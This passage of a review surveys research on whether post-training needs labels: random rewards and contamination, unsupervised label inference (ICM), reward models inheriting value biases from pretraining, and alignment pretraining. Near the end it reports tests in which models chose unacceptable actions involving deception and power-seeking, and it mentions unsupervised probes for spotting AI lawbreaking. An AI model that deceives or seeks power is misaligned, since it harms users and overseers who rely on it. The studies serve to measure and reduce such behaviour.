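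With the correct reward, the model improved steadily and eventually surpassed the best of 16 attempts by the starting model. Random rewards made training unstable and brought at most small gains, which faded between the 5-step and 10-step problems. Reversing the correct reward quickly ruined performance. Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, not mathematical ability, explains why random rewards helped on MATH-500. They argue that if ability were responsible, random rewards should also have helped on uncontaminated problems.

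That inference is too strong, because RandomCalculation isn't just newer than MATH-500 but also tests a different skill. Evaluating a long expression to many decimal places requires little of the problem-solving that MATH-500 tests, so a model could have unused ability in one and not the other. The correct reward also gave more detailed feedback than a yes-or-no answer key, which widened the gap between correct and random rewards. Still, the experiment shows that the apparent success of random rewards doesn't extend to mathematics in general, even for the model where it was most striking.

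### Clipping and the quality of answers

*Exploration vs Exploitation*, by Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), studies random rewards on data that the researchers consider clean because none of their training datasets appear among the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math. Checking a list of sources gives weaker evidence than using newly generated problems, since copies of a dataset can also reach a model through ordinary web pages.

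Chen and colleagues disagree with Shao and colleagues about clipping. In the original experiments, random rewards produced no reliable gain once clipping was off, although some runs still improved by chance. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping. Chen and colleagues argue that clipping mainly reduces entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next words. They found that performance could improve whether entropy rose or fell, so reducing entropy does not necessarily make a model better.

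Their alternative explanation is that a more accurate model writes fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance, so random rewards damage it less than they would a weak model. This accounts for some of the difference between models, but less damage does not by itself explain an improvement. Shao and colleagues had already rejected a simpler version of the argument, pointing out that if most of the rewarded answers are correct, most of the penalised ones are too, because rewards are assigned regardless of correctness.

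Mao and colleagues later observed large gains in runs where clipping never took effect, so clipping is apparently not necessary for such gains, though it may make them more reliable.

### The same answers and coin tosses for two models

Mao and colleagues asked whether two released checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, which are copies of the model saved during its training, would respond differently to identical training on random rewards. One checkpoint came from the end of the main pretraining stage, after 3,896 billion tokens, or word fragments. The other came from 5 billion tokens into mid-training, a later stage with more carefully chosen data, including school mathematics problems.

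The researchers generated 1,000 arithmetic word problems from templates and kept 200 for testing. Each checkpoint wrote four answers to each of 500 training problems. Then both checkpoints trained on both sets of answers, with the same coin tosses and the same starting values for the trainable weights. There was no clipping. The researchers repeated this 16 times with new answers and new tosses:

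| Source of the answers | Model trained | Score before | Mean gain, in points | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| End of pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Mid-training | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The mid-training checkpoint gained more on average with either set of answers. Both models trained on the same answers with the same rewards, so some property of the model itself must also affect the gain.

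The scores of 80.0 and 57.0 per cent are the best of 16 runs and overstate the usual result. In the group that produced the 80.0, nine of the 16 runs ended below the starting score, and the median score was 11.5 per cent. Leaving out the best run reduces the mean gain from 4.5 points to about 0.4.

The statistical evidence is also limited. Of six comparisons planned in advance, only one remained significant after correction for multiple tests. In that comparison, both models trained on answers from the end of pretraining, and the mid-training checkpoint's score changed more, up or down, than the other model's. The planned tests did not establish that the mid-training checkpoint improved more.

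The comparison also depends on scoring, because the main scoring program can pick up the wrong number if a model answers a question and then invents another question. When the researchers ignored everything after the start of a new question, the earlier checkpoint's score before training rose from 2.5 to 41.5 per cent, while the later one's rose only from 13.5 to 14.5. Training still raised the later checkpoint's score on this measure, to an average of 38.4 or 39.3 per cent depending on the source of the answers. Both averages are slightly below the earlier checkpoint's 41.5 per cent before training, so some of the improvement may be in how the model presents its answers.

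### Random text with a mathematics instruction

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training problems with strings of random tokens and again gave coin-toss rewards. They started from the last mid-training checkpoint, which scored 20.5 per cent. In one version, only the question was random, and the prompt still included the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show its reasoning. In the other, the whole prompt was random. They ran each version 32 times and tested the models on real arithmetic problems.

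With the instruction, the best run reached 68.5 per cent, but the average fell to 17.5 per cent. Four runs gained more than ten points, while eight ended at 5 per cent or below. Without the instruction, the average was 20.4 per cent and no run ended above 23.0 per cent. The instruction therefore made scores change much more in both directions, but the experiment did not show that it made improvement more likely. The fully random prompts also excluded digits and words such as "solve" and "answer", so the instruction was not the only difference.

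Training on real arithmetic questions did no better than training on random strings with the instruction. The 32 runs with real questions averaged 14.0 per cent, with three large gains and 15 collapses. For this checkpoint, the large improvements did not depend on training on actual problems. Perhaps the instruction led the model to write something like a mathematical solution, and the coin-toss rewards occasionally reinforced a useful way of doing so.

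Other models gave mixed results. With the instruction and random strings, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 44.3 to 50.8 per cent on average over eight runs, while Llama-3.1-8B fell from 25.5 to 16.6. Mao and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Clay and colleagues, in which Qwen2.5-Math improved when trained on mathematics prompts with random rewards. With prompts from general chatbot conversations instead, it improved little on one mathematics test and got worse on another.

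### Three stages of training

Mao and colleagues propose random rewards as a way of measuring what a model could learn to do without being told which answers are right. They call this broader property "reachability" and define it as

$$\mathrm{Reach}_B(\theta_0) = \sup_{\mathcal{A}\in\mathfrak{A}} \mathbb{E}_U\big[J(\mathcal{A}_B(\theta_0;U))\big].$$

θ₀ is the starting model, *J* is its test score and *B* is the training budget. 𝔄 is the set of permitted training procedures, and *U* represents the random choices in a run. Reachability is the highest average score that any permitted procedure can achieve within the budget. The average gain from random rewards is a lower bound on the improvement possible without an answer key.

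The researchers also prove that independent coin tosses carry no information about correctness. If training never uses the answer key, replacing it with a different key leaves the probabilities of all possible training runs unchanged. Choosing the best run afterwards, however, does use the key. Picking one of eight runs can add up to three bits of information, which is very little but can be enough to pick out one good model from seven bad ones.

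They trained 37 OLMo-2 checkpoints on the arithmetic problems, with four runs per checkpoint for correct rewards and eight for random rewards. Four checkpoints show the pattern:

| Checkpoint | Score before | Correct rewards, mean | Random rewards, mean | Random rewards, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, 34 billion tokens | 0.5% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Pretraining, 3,896 billion tokens | 2.5% | 82.0% | 6.8% | 13.0% |
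| Mid-training, 5 billion tokens | 13.5% | 99.4% | 40.3% | 77.5% |
| Mid-training, 50 billion tokens | 20.5% | 99.4% | 13.8% | 23.5% |

Mao and colleagues call the first stage "dormant" because neither correct nor random rewards help. In the "receptive" stage, which the model had reached by the end of pretraining, correct rewards help a lot and random ones very little. In the "autodidactic" (self-taught) stage, which begins with mid-training, random rewards can also produce large gains.

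The last row shows how unstable the third stage is. Across the 12 mid-training checkpoints, the average change with random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points at only three of them. The average score across all 12 was 18.5 per cent before training, 22.2 per cent after random rewards and 94.5 per cent after correct rewards. On these new problems, the answer key made a very large difference on average, although some individual runs did well without it.

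Of the 96 mid-training runs with random rewards, 35 scored at least 50 per cent at some point, but only 15 did so at the end of the run. All 15 fell below 50 per cent when the scoring program required the answer in the requested format, and 11 scored zero. Some of the rejected answers were mathematically right but left out the required marker, so the strict score understates the model's skill at arithmetic.

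The three stages also depend on the task. After 462 billion tokens of pretraining, when arithmetic training still achieved very little, correct rewards raised the score on a test about where invented people live from 3.0 to about 97 per cent. Random rewards produced some runs above 75 per cent during mid-training, but they lowered the average at all four mid-training checkpoints tested, in one case from 66.0 to 39.8 per cent. The facts were invented, so memorised answers could not have helped.

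### Memorised answers and unused ability

In this dispute, "leakage" can mean that a model memorised the test answers, or that it learned a method in pretraining that it doesn't reliably use. Either could produce a high score after training on random rewards, and so make correct rewards seem unimportant. Qwen2.5-Math-7B probably had both advantages on MATH-500, since it could complete many of the questions from memory and already tended to write code, which worked well.

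Testing a model on new problems helps distinguish memorised answers from methods it can apply, because a memorised answer is useless for a new question. The results of Wu and colleagues make it likely that memorisation accounted for much of the gain on MATH-500. But Mao and colleagues observed occasional large gains on newly generated problems, which memorised answers are unlikely to explain. Random rewards could not have taught the model arithmetic, so the runs with these gains must have drawn largely on what it had learned earlier.

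The fresh problems should also be the same kind as the originals. Otherwise, a failure might only mean that the model lacks the method for a different task. New versions of MATH-500 problems, with different numbers and stories, would be a closer comparison than long arithmetic expressions.

A laboratory that wants to use fewer labels needs to know whether its model has unused ability or has memorised the test. A small number of labels may be enough for a model with unused ability to do well on new questions of the same kind. A model that has memorised the test will also keep its high score as the laboratory removes labels, but it may not do as well on users' questions, which are not on the test.

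## Training without labels, and targets the model cannot guess

A researcher can also remove the labels and have the pretrained model write its own. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, did this with an algorithm called internal coherence maximisation (ICM), which searches for the labels that fit together best according to the model. They applied it to helpfulness as well as mathematics, so their results are more informative about preference labels than those from experiments with random rewards.

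### Labels that predict one another

Each example is a claim to mark true or false, such as a claim that one response is more helpful than another. The first part of ICM's score, mutual predictability, measures how well the model can guess each label from the rest. The algorithm puts all the other labelled examples in the prompt, records the probability that the model gives to the remaining label, and adds up the logarithms:

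$$\mathcal{P}_\theta(D) = \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big).$$

Here *D* is the set of examples with their current labels, *y_i* is the label for example *x_i*, and θ is the model's weights. If honesty is labelled more harmless than lying, the model can predict that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on the tests, because both judgements follow from one idea of harmlessness. The labels would be harder to predict if they ranked honesty as more harmless than lying but cheating as more harmless than writing correct code.

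Marking every claim true would also make the labels predictable. The second part of the score, *I*(*D*), therefore counts contradictions. "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" cannot both be true, nor can two different answers to the same mathematics problem. The combined score is

$$U(D) = \alpha\,\mathcal{P}_\theta(D) - I(D),$$

where α sets the weight of predictability. A thousand claims have 2^1000 possible labellings, so ICM can't try them all. It searches as follows:

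1. Label about eight examples at random and resolve any contradictions.
2. Pick another example, or return to an old one, and give it the label that the model considers most likely given the others.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, compare the consistent ways of labelling that pair and use the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if *U* rises. If *U* falls by an amount *d*, keep the change with probability e^(−*d*/*T*), then go back to step 2.

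The "temperature" *T* starts at 10 and falls as the search continues. At first, the search accepts a change that lowers the score by 2 82 per cent of the time, but after 1,000 steps it does so only about 21 per cent of the time. Because it often accepts such changes early on, the search can recover from a bad start. When Wen and colleagues made all the initial labels wrong, accuracy fell only moderately.

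The initial random labels contain no information about the target, so that information must come from elsewhere. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, argue that the pretrained model already contains it. They analyse a close relative of ICM that predicts each answer only from the earlier ones. Here, the most coherent set of answers is the one that takes the fewest bits to describe using the model. Their accuracy guarantee, like the Occam bound, weakens as the correct answers become less probable under the model.

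### Inferred labels compared with real ones

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models on 2,048 to 2,560 examples per task. For TruthfulQA, the model judges whether an answer to a question that invites a common misconception is right. For GSM8K, it judges solutions to school mathematics problems, and for Alpaca, it judges which of two responses is more helpful and harmless.

| Task | Accuracy with a prompt alone | After training on supplied labels | After training on ICM's labels |
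|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 60% | 92.0% (correct labels) | 90.9% |
| GSM8K | 48% | 78.1% (correct labels) | 77.0% |
| Alpaca | 50% | 65.5% (crowd workers' labels) | 68.0% |

The correct labels for TruthfulQA add 32 points over a prompt alone, but about one point over ICM, a much stronger zero-label baseline.

On Alpaca, ICM beat training on human labels, but people could have provided better labels, because each training label was one person's judgement while each test label was the majority of four. On another task, guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote, hired annotators were right 60 per cent of the time. ICM reached 79.7 per cent, compared with 80.5 for training on correct labels. If a model is better at a task than its labellers, removing their labels may not lower its accuracy.

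The TruthfulQA result looks better than it should. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues report in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that they derived the consistency rule for this dataset from the correct labels. The rule required two answers to the same question to receive the same label if their correct labels matched, and opposite labels if they differed. For a question with eight answers, this leaves two possible labellings instead of 256, so if the model is sure about one answer, the rule determines the labels of the other seven.

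Shrivastava and colleagues also found that much simpler methods come close to ICM. A prompt containing a few examples with random labels recovered 53 to 93 per cent of the gap between a prompt with no examples and one with many correctly labelled examples. The random labels could not have conveyed the target, so the examples must have helped some other way, perhaps by clarifying the task and answer format. Using the model's own predictions as the next round's examples, and removing contradictions between rounds, recovered 83 to 100 per cent.

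They had trouble reproducing ICM itself. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75 per cent, then fell to about 46 before it finished 256 examples. The success of the simpler methods still supports the broader finding that these models can do about as well with few or no correct labels as with 2,000.

### An assistant without preference labels

Wen and colleagues then used a version of ICM for longer texts to train a chatbot. They took 5,000 pairs of outputs, described the task as "Output A is more helpful, harmless, and honest than Output B", and had the pretrained Claude 4 Sonnet infer the labels. They trained one reward model on these labels and another on production-quality human labels, then trained an assistant against each reward model for 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning.

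Wen and colleagues judged the assistants with a third reward model, a production version based on Claude 4 Opus, which scored their responses to prompts from RewardBench. The assistants' average scores were about equal. The one trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding. The researchers suspect that the human labels were better for tasks with clear right answers.

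In this comparison, a model from the same family as the two assistants judged their responses, rather than a person. It may have favoured an idea of helpfulness that Claude models share from pretraining. If so, the test could have missed some of what the human labels added.

In direct tests with Claude 4 Sonnet, the reward model trained on 5,000 human labels was more accurate on average than the unsupervised one. On two difficult parts of the benchmark, it reached 66 per cent, while most of the others were near chance. The assistants' average scores did not show this gain. The result also depends on the model. In an earlier version of the work, described by Wen, Ankner and colleagues in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, an assistant built on the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku beat its human-supervised counterpart.

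### Poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues designed one task to be impossible without labels. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and they counted that one as better. The instructions asked only which poem was better. ICM with Llama 70B did no better than random guessing.

The sun rule is a much simpler target than helpfulness. A one-line program can search a poem for a word, but nobody has a short program that recognises helpful answers without using a language model. If ICM had succeeded on helpfulness because the target was simple, it should have done even better on the poems. It succeeded because the model had learned the concept of helpfulness in pretraining and the task description specified that concept, whereas nothing indicated that the model should prefer poems that mention the sun.

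Helpfulness therefore did need to be specified. People had already specified most of it in the text used for pretraining, and the word "helpful" directed the model to that specification. A label count of zero omits both contributions.

Exactly one poem in each pair contained the word "sun", which the model could presumably recognise, so a search for coherent labels could in principle have settled on that difference. But a rule that mentioning the sun makes a poem better is about as coherent as a rule that it makes a poem worse, so the model would still have had to guess between them, and one label would be enough to settle which was right.

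This was a single arbitrary target, and the researchers expected the failure. Random-label control tasks can extend the test to many targets.

### When another concept is more prominent

A model may have the right concept but use a different one. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) found that unsupervised methods pick out whatever feature is most prominent in a model's internal activity, whether or not it is knowledge. One such method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), trains a probe, a simple classifier that reads this activity, to give opposite, confident verdicts on a claim and its negation. Farquhar and colleagues proved that arbitrary features can meet this requirement. For instance, if a professor in the prompt endorses one of two answers, "the professor agrees" is true of exactly one answer, just as "this is correct" is.

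Wen and colleagues added mutual predictability to deal with this problem, but a professor's opinion can also be predictable. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several unsupervised methods on datasets with such competing features. They used CCS, other probes, and bootstrapping, which feeds predictions back as examples. They did not test ICM, but bootstrapping produces labels of similar accuracy with less compute.

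In one experiment, the model had to choose between a right and a wrong solution to a GSM8K problem, and the prompt said that a professor agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one of the solutions changed most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and an unusual tense changed it by less than 2. None of the three features helped identify the right answer. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion reduced accuracy more because it was more prominent to the model.

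The other competing features were already in the data. One dataset has political statements with separate labels for factual correctness and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, every method except one group of combined probes agreed more with the labels for political leaning. When the prompt asked whether comments from news sites were sexually explicit, every unsupervised method except bootstrapping matched the labels for toxicity about as well as the labels for sexual explicitness, or better. In both cases, naming the right concept in the task description was not enough to make most methods favor it.

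Qiu and colleagues argue that coherence should rarely lead to a consistent but false set of beliefs, because the model's knowledge makes most such sets improbable. They leave open whether that knowledge is enough to identify the right set. The results on political statements suggest it often isn't enough, at least for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and the methods in that experiment.

#### Unbalanced training sets

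ICM's tests used roughly equal numbers of true and false claims, but someone without labels can't check the balance. When Canavan and colleagues trained probes only on correct GSM8K solutions, CCS did significantly worse than with a balanced set. To their surprise, it did as well or better when trained only on incorrect solutions.

They also tested whether methods could detect malicious sequences of computer commands. They measured this by AUROC, the probability that a method rates a random safe sequence as safer than a random malicious one, so 0.5 is chance. When 99 or 100 per cent of the training sequences were safe, no method that learned from them exceeded 0.75. A probe trained on labelled comparisons of numbers reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter one. In the larger model, labels about which number is bigger apparently helped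 the probe find a concept that was also useful for judging computer commands.

#### Questions without an answer

The third test mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions, such as views on gun rights, that have no correct answer. Ideally, a method would give the solutions very high or very low scores and the opinions scores in between. Canavan and colleagues measured this with

$$R = \frac{\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(G)+\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(P)+\tfrac14(\mu_G-\mu_P)^2}.$$

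*G* and *P* are the scores for the mathematics and the political opinions, and μ is the average of each. *R* is 100 per cent if every opinion gets the same score, equal to the average for mathematics, and 50 per cent if the two sets of scores have the same distribution. Some methods separated right from wrong solutions with an AUROC above 0.8, but every unsupervised method had an *R* below 60 per cent. When the averages are equal, an *R* below 60 per cent means that the variance of the political scores was more than two-thirds of the variance of the mathematics scores.

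A blog post about the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), reports that bootstrapping ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct. Those labels are coherent, but the answers they mark as correct are still opinions. A developer who relied on them would give the chatbot a political position that nobody had chosen.

### Opinions of particular groups

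Sometimes the political position is the target. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) uses ICM to infer the views of "personas", such as the people of a country or the supporters of a party. ICM used a pretrained model to label claims about each persona, for example that most people in Brazil would answer a survey question in a certain way. The researchers then put the labelled claims in a chat model's prompt and tested that model on other questions.

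On GlobalOpinionQA, which covers 13 countries in this study, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 71.7 per cent with inferred labels, 71.2 with real labels and 63.9 with no examples. A separate table in the paper gives 70.9 for real labels. With either figure, the difference between inferred and real labels means little, because accuracy with inferred labels ranged from 65.8 to 79.1 per cent across the four parts of the data. On American political surveys, the scores were 81.9 per cent with inferred labels and 81.0 with real ones.

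These averages include several failures. The inferred labels did not significantly improve performance for Nigeria or Russia, and performance for Brazil fell. In the American surveys, they helped with Democrats and Republicans but not Independents. About 90 per cent of the inferred labels were right for each of the two parties, compared with 76 per cent for Independents, whose opinions are probably harder to predict from one another.

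Mahbub and colleagues also changed some of the inferred labels at random, keeping the share of correct labels the same but making the set less coherent. They report that this lowered scores by about eight points on both survey datasets, although their detailed results for GlobalOpinionQA imply a drop of 4.7. Wen and colleagues likewise found that ICM's labels worked better than equally accurate labels with random errors. Coherent mistakes seem to do less harm than random ones, perhaps because they match how the model already represents the group, which helps only where that representation is roughly right.

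For Nigeria, four human labels raised accuracy by more than thirty points, to 70 per cent. The researchers supplied real answers to the four questions on which the model was least certain, fixed those labels, and ran ICM again. Labelling four randomly chosen questions instead gave 42 per cent. These searches used a single random seed, so luck may account for some of the difference.

Four true-or-false labels are far too few to teach a model what Nigerians think about dozens of issues. If the gain is real, the labels must have moved the search towards a description of Nigerian opinion that the model could already produce. A label-ablation curve for this persona would rise steeply and then perhaps flatten after four labels, but that shape would not show that Nigerian opinion is simple.

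### The human input that remains

ICM uses no training labels, but people still make several choices that affect the result. The method's developers write in a post, also titled *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, that ICM still needs a task description or a constitution (a written set of principles). The description for the Claude assistant has 60 characters, or about 60 bits, which is roughly as much information as 500 preference labels could convey if 30 per cent were wrong. In a comment on the post, someone who tried to replicate the work suggests that words such as "truthfulness" and "helpfulness" serve as "semantic anchors" and account for much of the method's success.

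Somebody also has to choose the inputs, and the unbalanced training sets show that this choice can matter even when the inputs have no labels. Mahbub and colleagues kept 180 survey questions that had two or three possible answers and complete results for all 13 countries. Pollsters had already decided that those questions were worth asking. The chat model that answered the test questions had also been instruction-tuned, so the labels in its prompt were not its only guidance.

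The consistency rule is another human contribution, because a person decides which claims contradict each other. On Alpaca, removing the rule almost always led ICM to give every example the same label. The rule excludes such useless solutions without specifying what makes a response helpful.

Finally, researchers need test labels to know whether the method worked. Without them, nobody could have told that ICM had succeeded on Alpaca and failed on the poems. For some unsupervised probes, Canavan and colleagues also used the correct labels to decide which end of the scale meant "true", choosing whichever gave the better AUROC. They warn that a method could fail without anyone knowing when no such labels exist, for example when it is used to look for AI lawbreaking that people would not notice.

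### Targets that models already represent

One could object that the sun-poem example has little practical importance, because pretrained models already represent most useful targets. Few developers want a chatbot that judges poems by whether they mention the sun, and most want helpful answers, correct sums and safe code, which people discuss at length in pretraining text.

Good evidence supports part of this reply. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* describes training pretrained models on good responses without showing them the instructions. These models won more than 40 per cent of comparisons with models trained on both, while pretrained models with no further training won less than 10 per cent. Even the pretrained models assigned a higher probability to a fitting response than to a good response to a different instruction. They had already learned much of the connection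 between instructions and responses, although they assigned even higher probabilities to other kinds of text.

The reply gives a laboratory with a common target and a capable model a reason to try fewer labels. But it explains the flat curve by what the model learned in pretraining, so it can't also support the claim that the objective itself needs little human input.

Even when a model can represent a target, something must still select it from the alternatives. Suppose a pharmacy wants its chatbot to refer every question about a child's dose to a pharmacist, even when the chatbot could answer correctly. The model can represent both answering and referring, but coherence alone doesn't determine which the pharmacy prefers. A sentence of instructions might be enough for ordinary cases, and labels could settle the awkward ones, such as a question about a 17-year-old. Many practical targets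 probably combine familiar concepts according to local choices like this.

Labels can help even when the target is familiar to the model. Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training sets for GSM8K and Alpaca from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000. Fine-tuning on correct labels then gained roughly 10 percentage points, while the unsupervised methods gained less, did not improve, or collapsed to near chance. The researchers did not run ICM at this size. They suggest that the larger training runs taught the models something new. An ablation from 2,000 labels to zero would not have shown this benefit, because simple unsupervised methods performed nearly as well as correct labels over that range.

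## The same labels on different pretrained models

A researcher can also keep the labels and change the model that learns from them. If two pretrained models train on identical preference pairs with identical settings and end up with different preferences, the difference must come from the models or from chance. Mao and colleagues used this design when they trained two OLMo checkpoints on the same answers, labeled by the same coin tosses. With real preference labels, the design shows how much of an objective the labels do not determine.

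When several rules fit the labels, the learner's prior determines which one it learns, as in the Occam bound. Two models with different priors can fit every label and still learn rules that give different outputs on inputs the labels did not cover.

### "Love" and "Freedom"

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) looked for such disagreements in ten public reward models. All ten ranked in the top 40 on RewardBench, a benchmark that checks whether a reward model gives the better of two answers a higher score. Four started from Google's Gemma 2 language models and six from Meta's Llama 3.

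The method came from a 2025 study by several of the same researchers. They had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A Gemma-based model scored variations of "Love" highest, while a Llama-based model that the same developer had trained on the same preference data favored variations of "Freedom".

The 2026 study used lists of words that psychologists associate with two kinds of value. Agency concerns individual goals and includes words such as "freedom" and "success", while communion concerns relationships and includes "love" and "family". The study scored only the listed words this time, but used 54 versions of the question. Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. When the question asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed, so the models were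 not simply favouring familiar words.

These preferences are relative. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens for the Llama-based models included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. For the Gemma-based models, the averages were 5 communion words and 0 agency words.

The ten models also differed in size and training data, so this comparison alone doesn't show where the pattern came from. Christian and colleagues found the same pattern in the word probabilities of the pretrained Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, before any instruction tuning. To compare the instruction-tuned versions, they gave each token the score

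$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)(\log q - \log p),$$

where *p* is its probability under Gemma and *q* its probability under Llama. The difference in logarithms corresponds to the reward in DPO. The weight in front suppresses tokens that neither model would write. A word with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.6 scores about 1.25, while one with probabilities of 10^−12 and 10^−8 scores almost zero, although its ratio is larger.

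Of 85,517 shared tokens, "Freedom" had the highest score and, apart from a formatting symbol, "Love" had the lowest. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of larger and smaller models from the two families, and the gap generally grew with model size.

### Adding preference pairs

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with identical settings. They used 77,000 preference pairs from the Skywork dataset, or between 13,000 and 106,000 from the Unified Feedback dataset.

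With the Skywork pairs, the gap between the two models was widest at the start. It narrowed over roughly the first 4,000 of 9,578 updates, then stabilised without closing. Training moved the models towards each other. The Gemma-based model came to score "choice" higher and "neighbors" lower, while the Llama-based model came to score "families" higher and "accuracy" lower.

The final gap was smaller when the researchers used more pairs, and the source of the pairs made little difference. They estimate that it took at least about 100,000 pairs to mitigate the gap. Each run made two passes through its data, so the largest Unified Feedback run had about eight times as many updates as the smallest. Longer training could explain part of the improvement, although in the Skywork run the gap stopped narrowing well before training ended.

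The figure of 100,000 also depends on the models. Reward models built on Qwen2.5-3B favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based ones, and their gap with the Llama-based models remained after 106,000 pairs. Two reward models from another group, one based on Llama and one on Gemma, still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs. That group designed its training method to preserve the original model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved the model's bias.

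Most pairs in general-purpose datasets probably have little to do with whether love matters more than freedom. A laboratory that cared about this question could write pairs about it and would presumably need far fewer than 100,000. The number of labels needed to change a preference therefore depends partly on what share of them address it.

Christian and colleagues acknowledge that they trained only small models, tested mainly one-word answers, and tracked only two dimensions of value during training. They expect that correcting many dimensions at once could take even more data. The 2025 study found similar patterns in answers of up to nine tokens, and the public reward models had up to 27 billion parameters, so the effect extends beyond the smallest models and single words. Training a chatbot against each reward model would show more directly how much the differences matter to users.

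### Similar scores with different values

Machine-learning researchers use "model multiplicity" to describe models that score about the same on a benchmark but differ internally or in individual decisions. Christian and colleagues call their results an example of this, but note that the differences they found vary by model family rather than by random seed.

A label-ablation curve can miss such differences. Suppose a laboratory trains one reward model on 13,000 pairs and another on 106,000, and both get the same benchmark score. The laboratory might conclude that the other 93,000 pairs were redundant, even if those pairs had reduced a bias from pretraining that the benchmark did not measure.

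Parts of RewardBench hardly distinguish between models. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 40 chat models on the same small preference dataset, tuning the learning rate for each. All of them scored between 90 and 95 per cent on the "Chat" questions, but on RewardBench overall, the best models beat Llama models of similar size by 3 to 14 per cent.

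Ahrabian and colleagues also compared versions of Llama-3.1-8B from before and after fine-tuning on demonstrations. After training on the same preference labels, the pretrained version scored 72.9 overall and the fine-tuned version scored 84.2. Their respective scores were 93.9 and 95.3 on "Chat", and 64.7 and 84.9 on safety. A curve based only on the "Chat" questions would show little of the benefit of the demonstrations.

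A reward model's scores can also depend on which pretrained model it was built from. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models rank text from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models do, even after accounting for the preference data. A lab that tests its chatbot with a reward model from the same family may therefore overestimate the chatbot's quality.

### Swapping both the model and the data

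Changing both the labels and the model lets us compare their effects. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen model and a Llama model on each of two preference datasets, using two training algorithms. They then gave the models situations, such as someone asking for an opinion of a bad cake, and had them choose among replies. From these choices they estimated how much weight each model gave to being informative and to being kind.

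As expected, both models gave more weight to being informative after training on a dataset that emphasised truthfulness and following instructions than after training on one that emphasised harmlessness. But the Qwen model remained more informative than the Llama model with either dataset.

These weights changed most in the first quarter of training. Each model made one pass through the pairs, so plotting the weights against the number of pairs used would give curves that level off early, at different heights for the two models. The levelling off doesn't mean that the models had learned everything in the labels, or that they had learned the same thing.

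Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, ran a similar swap with three random seeds. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets and measured 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate".

A silhouette score is near 1 when groups are clearly separate and near 0 when they overlap. Grouping the models by pretrained model gave a score of 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping by instruction data and 0.014 for random grouping. Pretraining therefore explained more than the instruction data, though the groups still overlapped a great deal. Some biases were near zero with one seed and much stronger with another, so anyone running a swap with only one run per model could mistake chance for inheritance. The two pretrained models also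 have different architectures, so the result is hard to attribute to pretraining data alone.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in their pretraining data about AI. They trained one on ordinary web text. For another, they added synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1 per cent of its data. They then gave both models identical post-training on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs.

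In a test that offered an acceptable and an unacceptable action in each situation, the first model chose the unacceptable one 34 per cent of the time and the second 9 per cent. The synthetic documents covered the same situations, which probably helped the second model. However, before post-training, the second model also did much better on questions the documents had not covered, choosing the unacceptable action 6 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for the first.

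The 270,000 pairs left such a large gap partly because few of them addressed the tested behaviour. The safety examples in post-training mostly covered misuse and toxic language, while the test covered deception and power-seeking. A third model, pretrained on extra documents about AI systems behaving badly, did worse than the first before post-training but better afterwards. An advantage or disadvantage from pretraining can therefore reverse during post-training.

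### Pretraining measured as extra data

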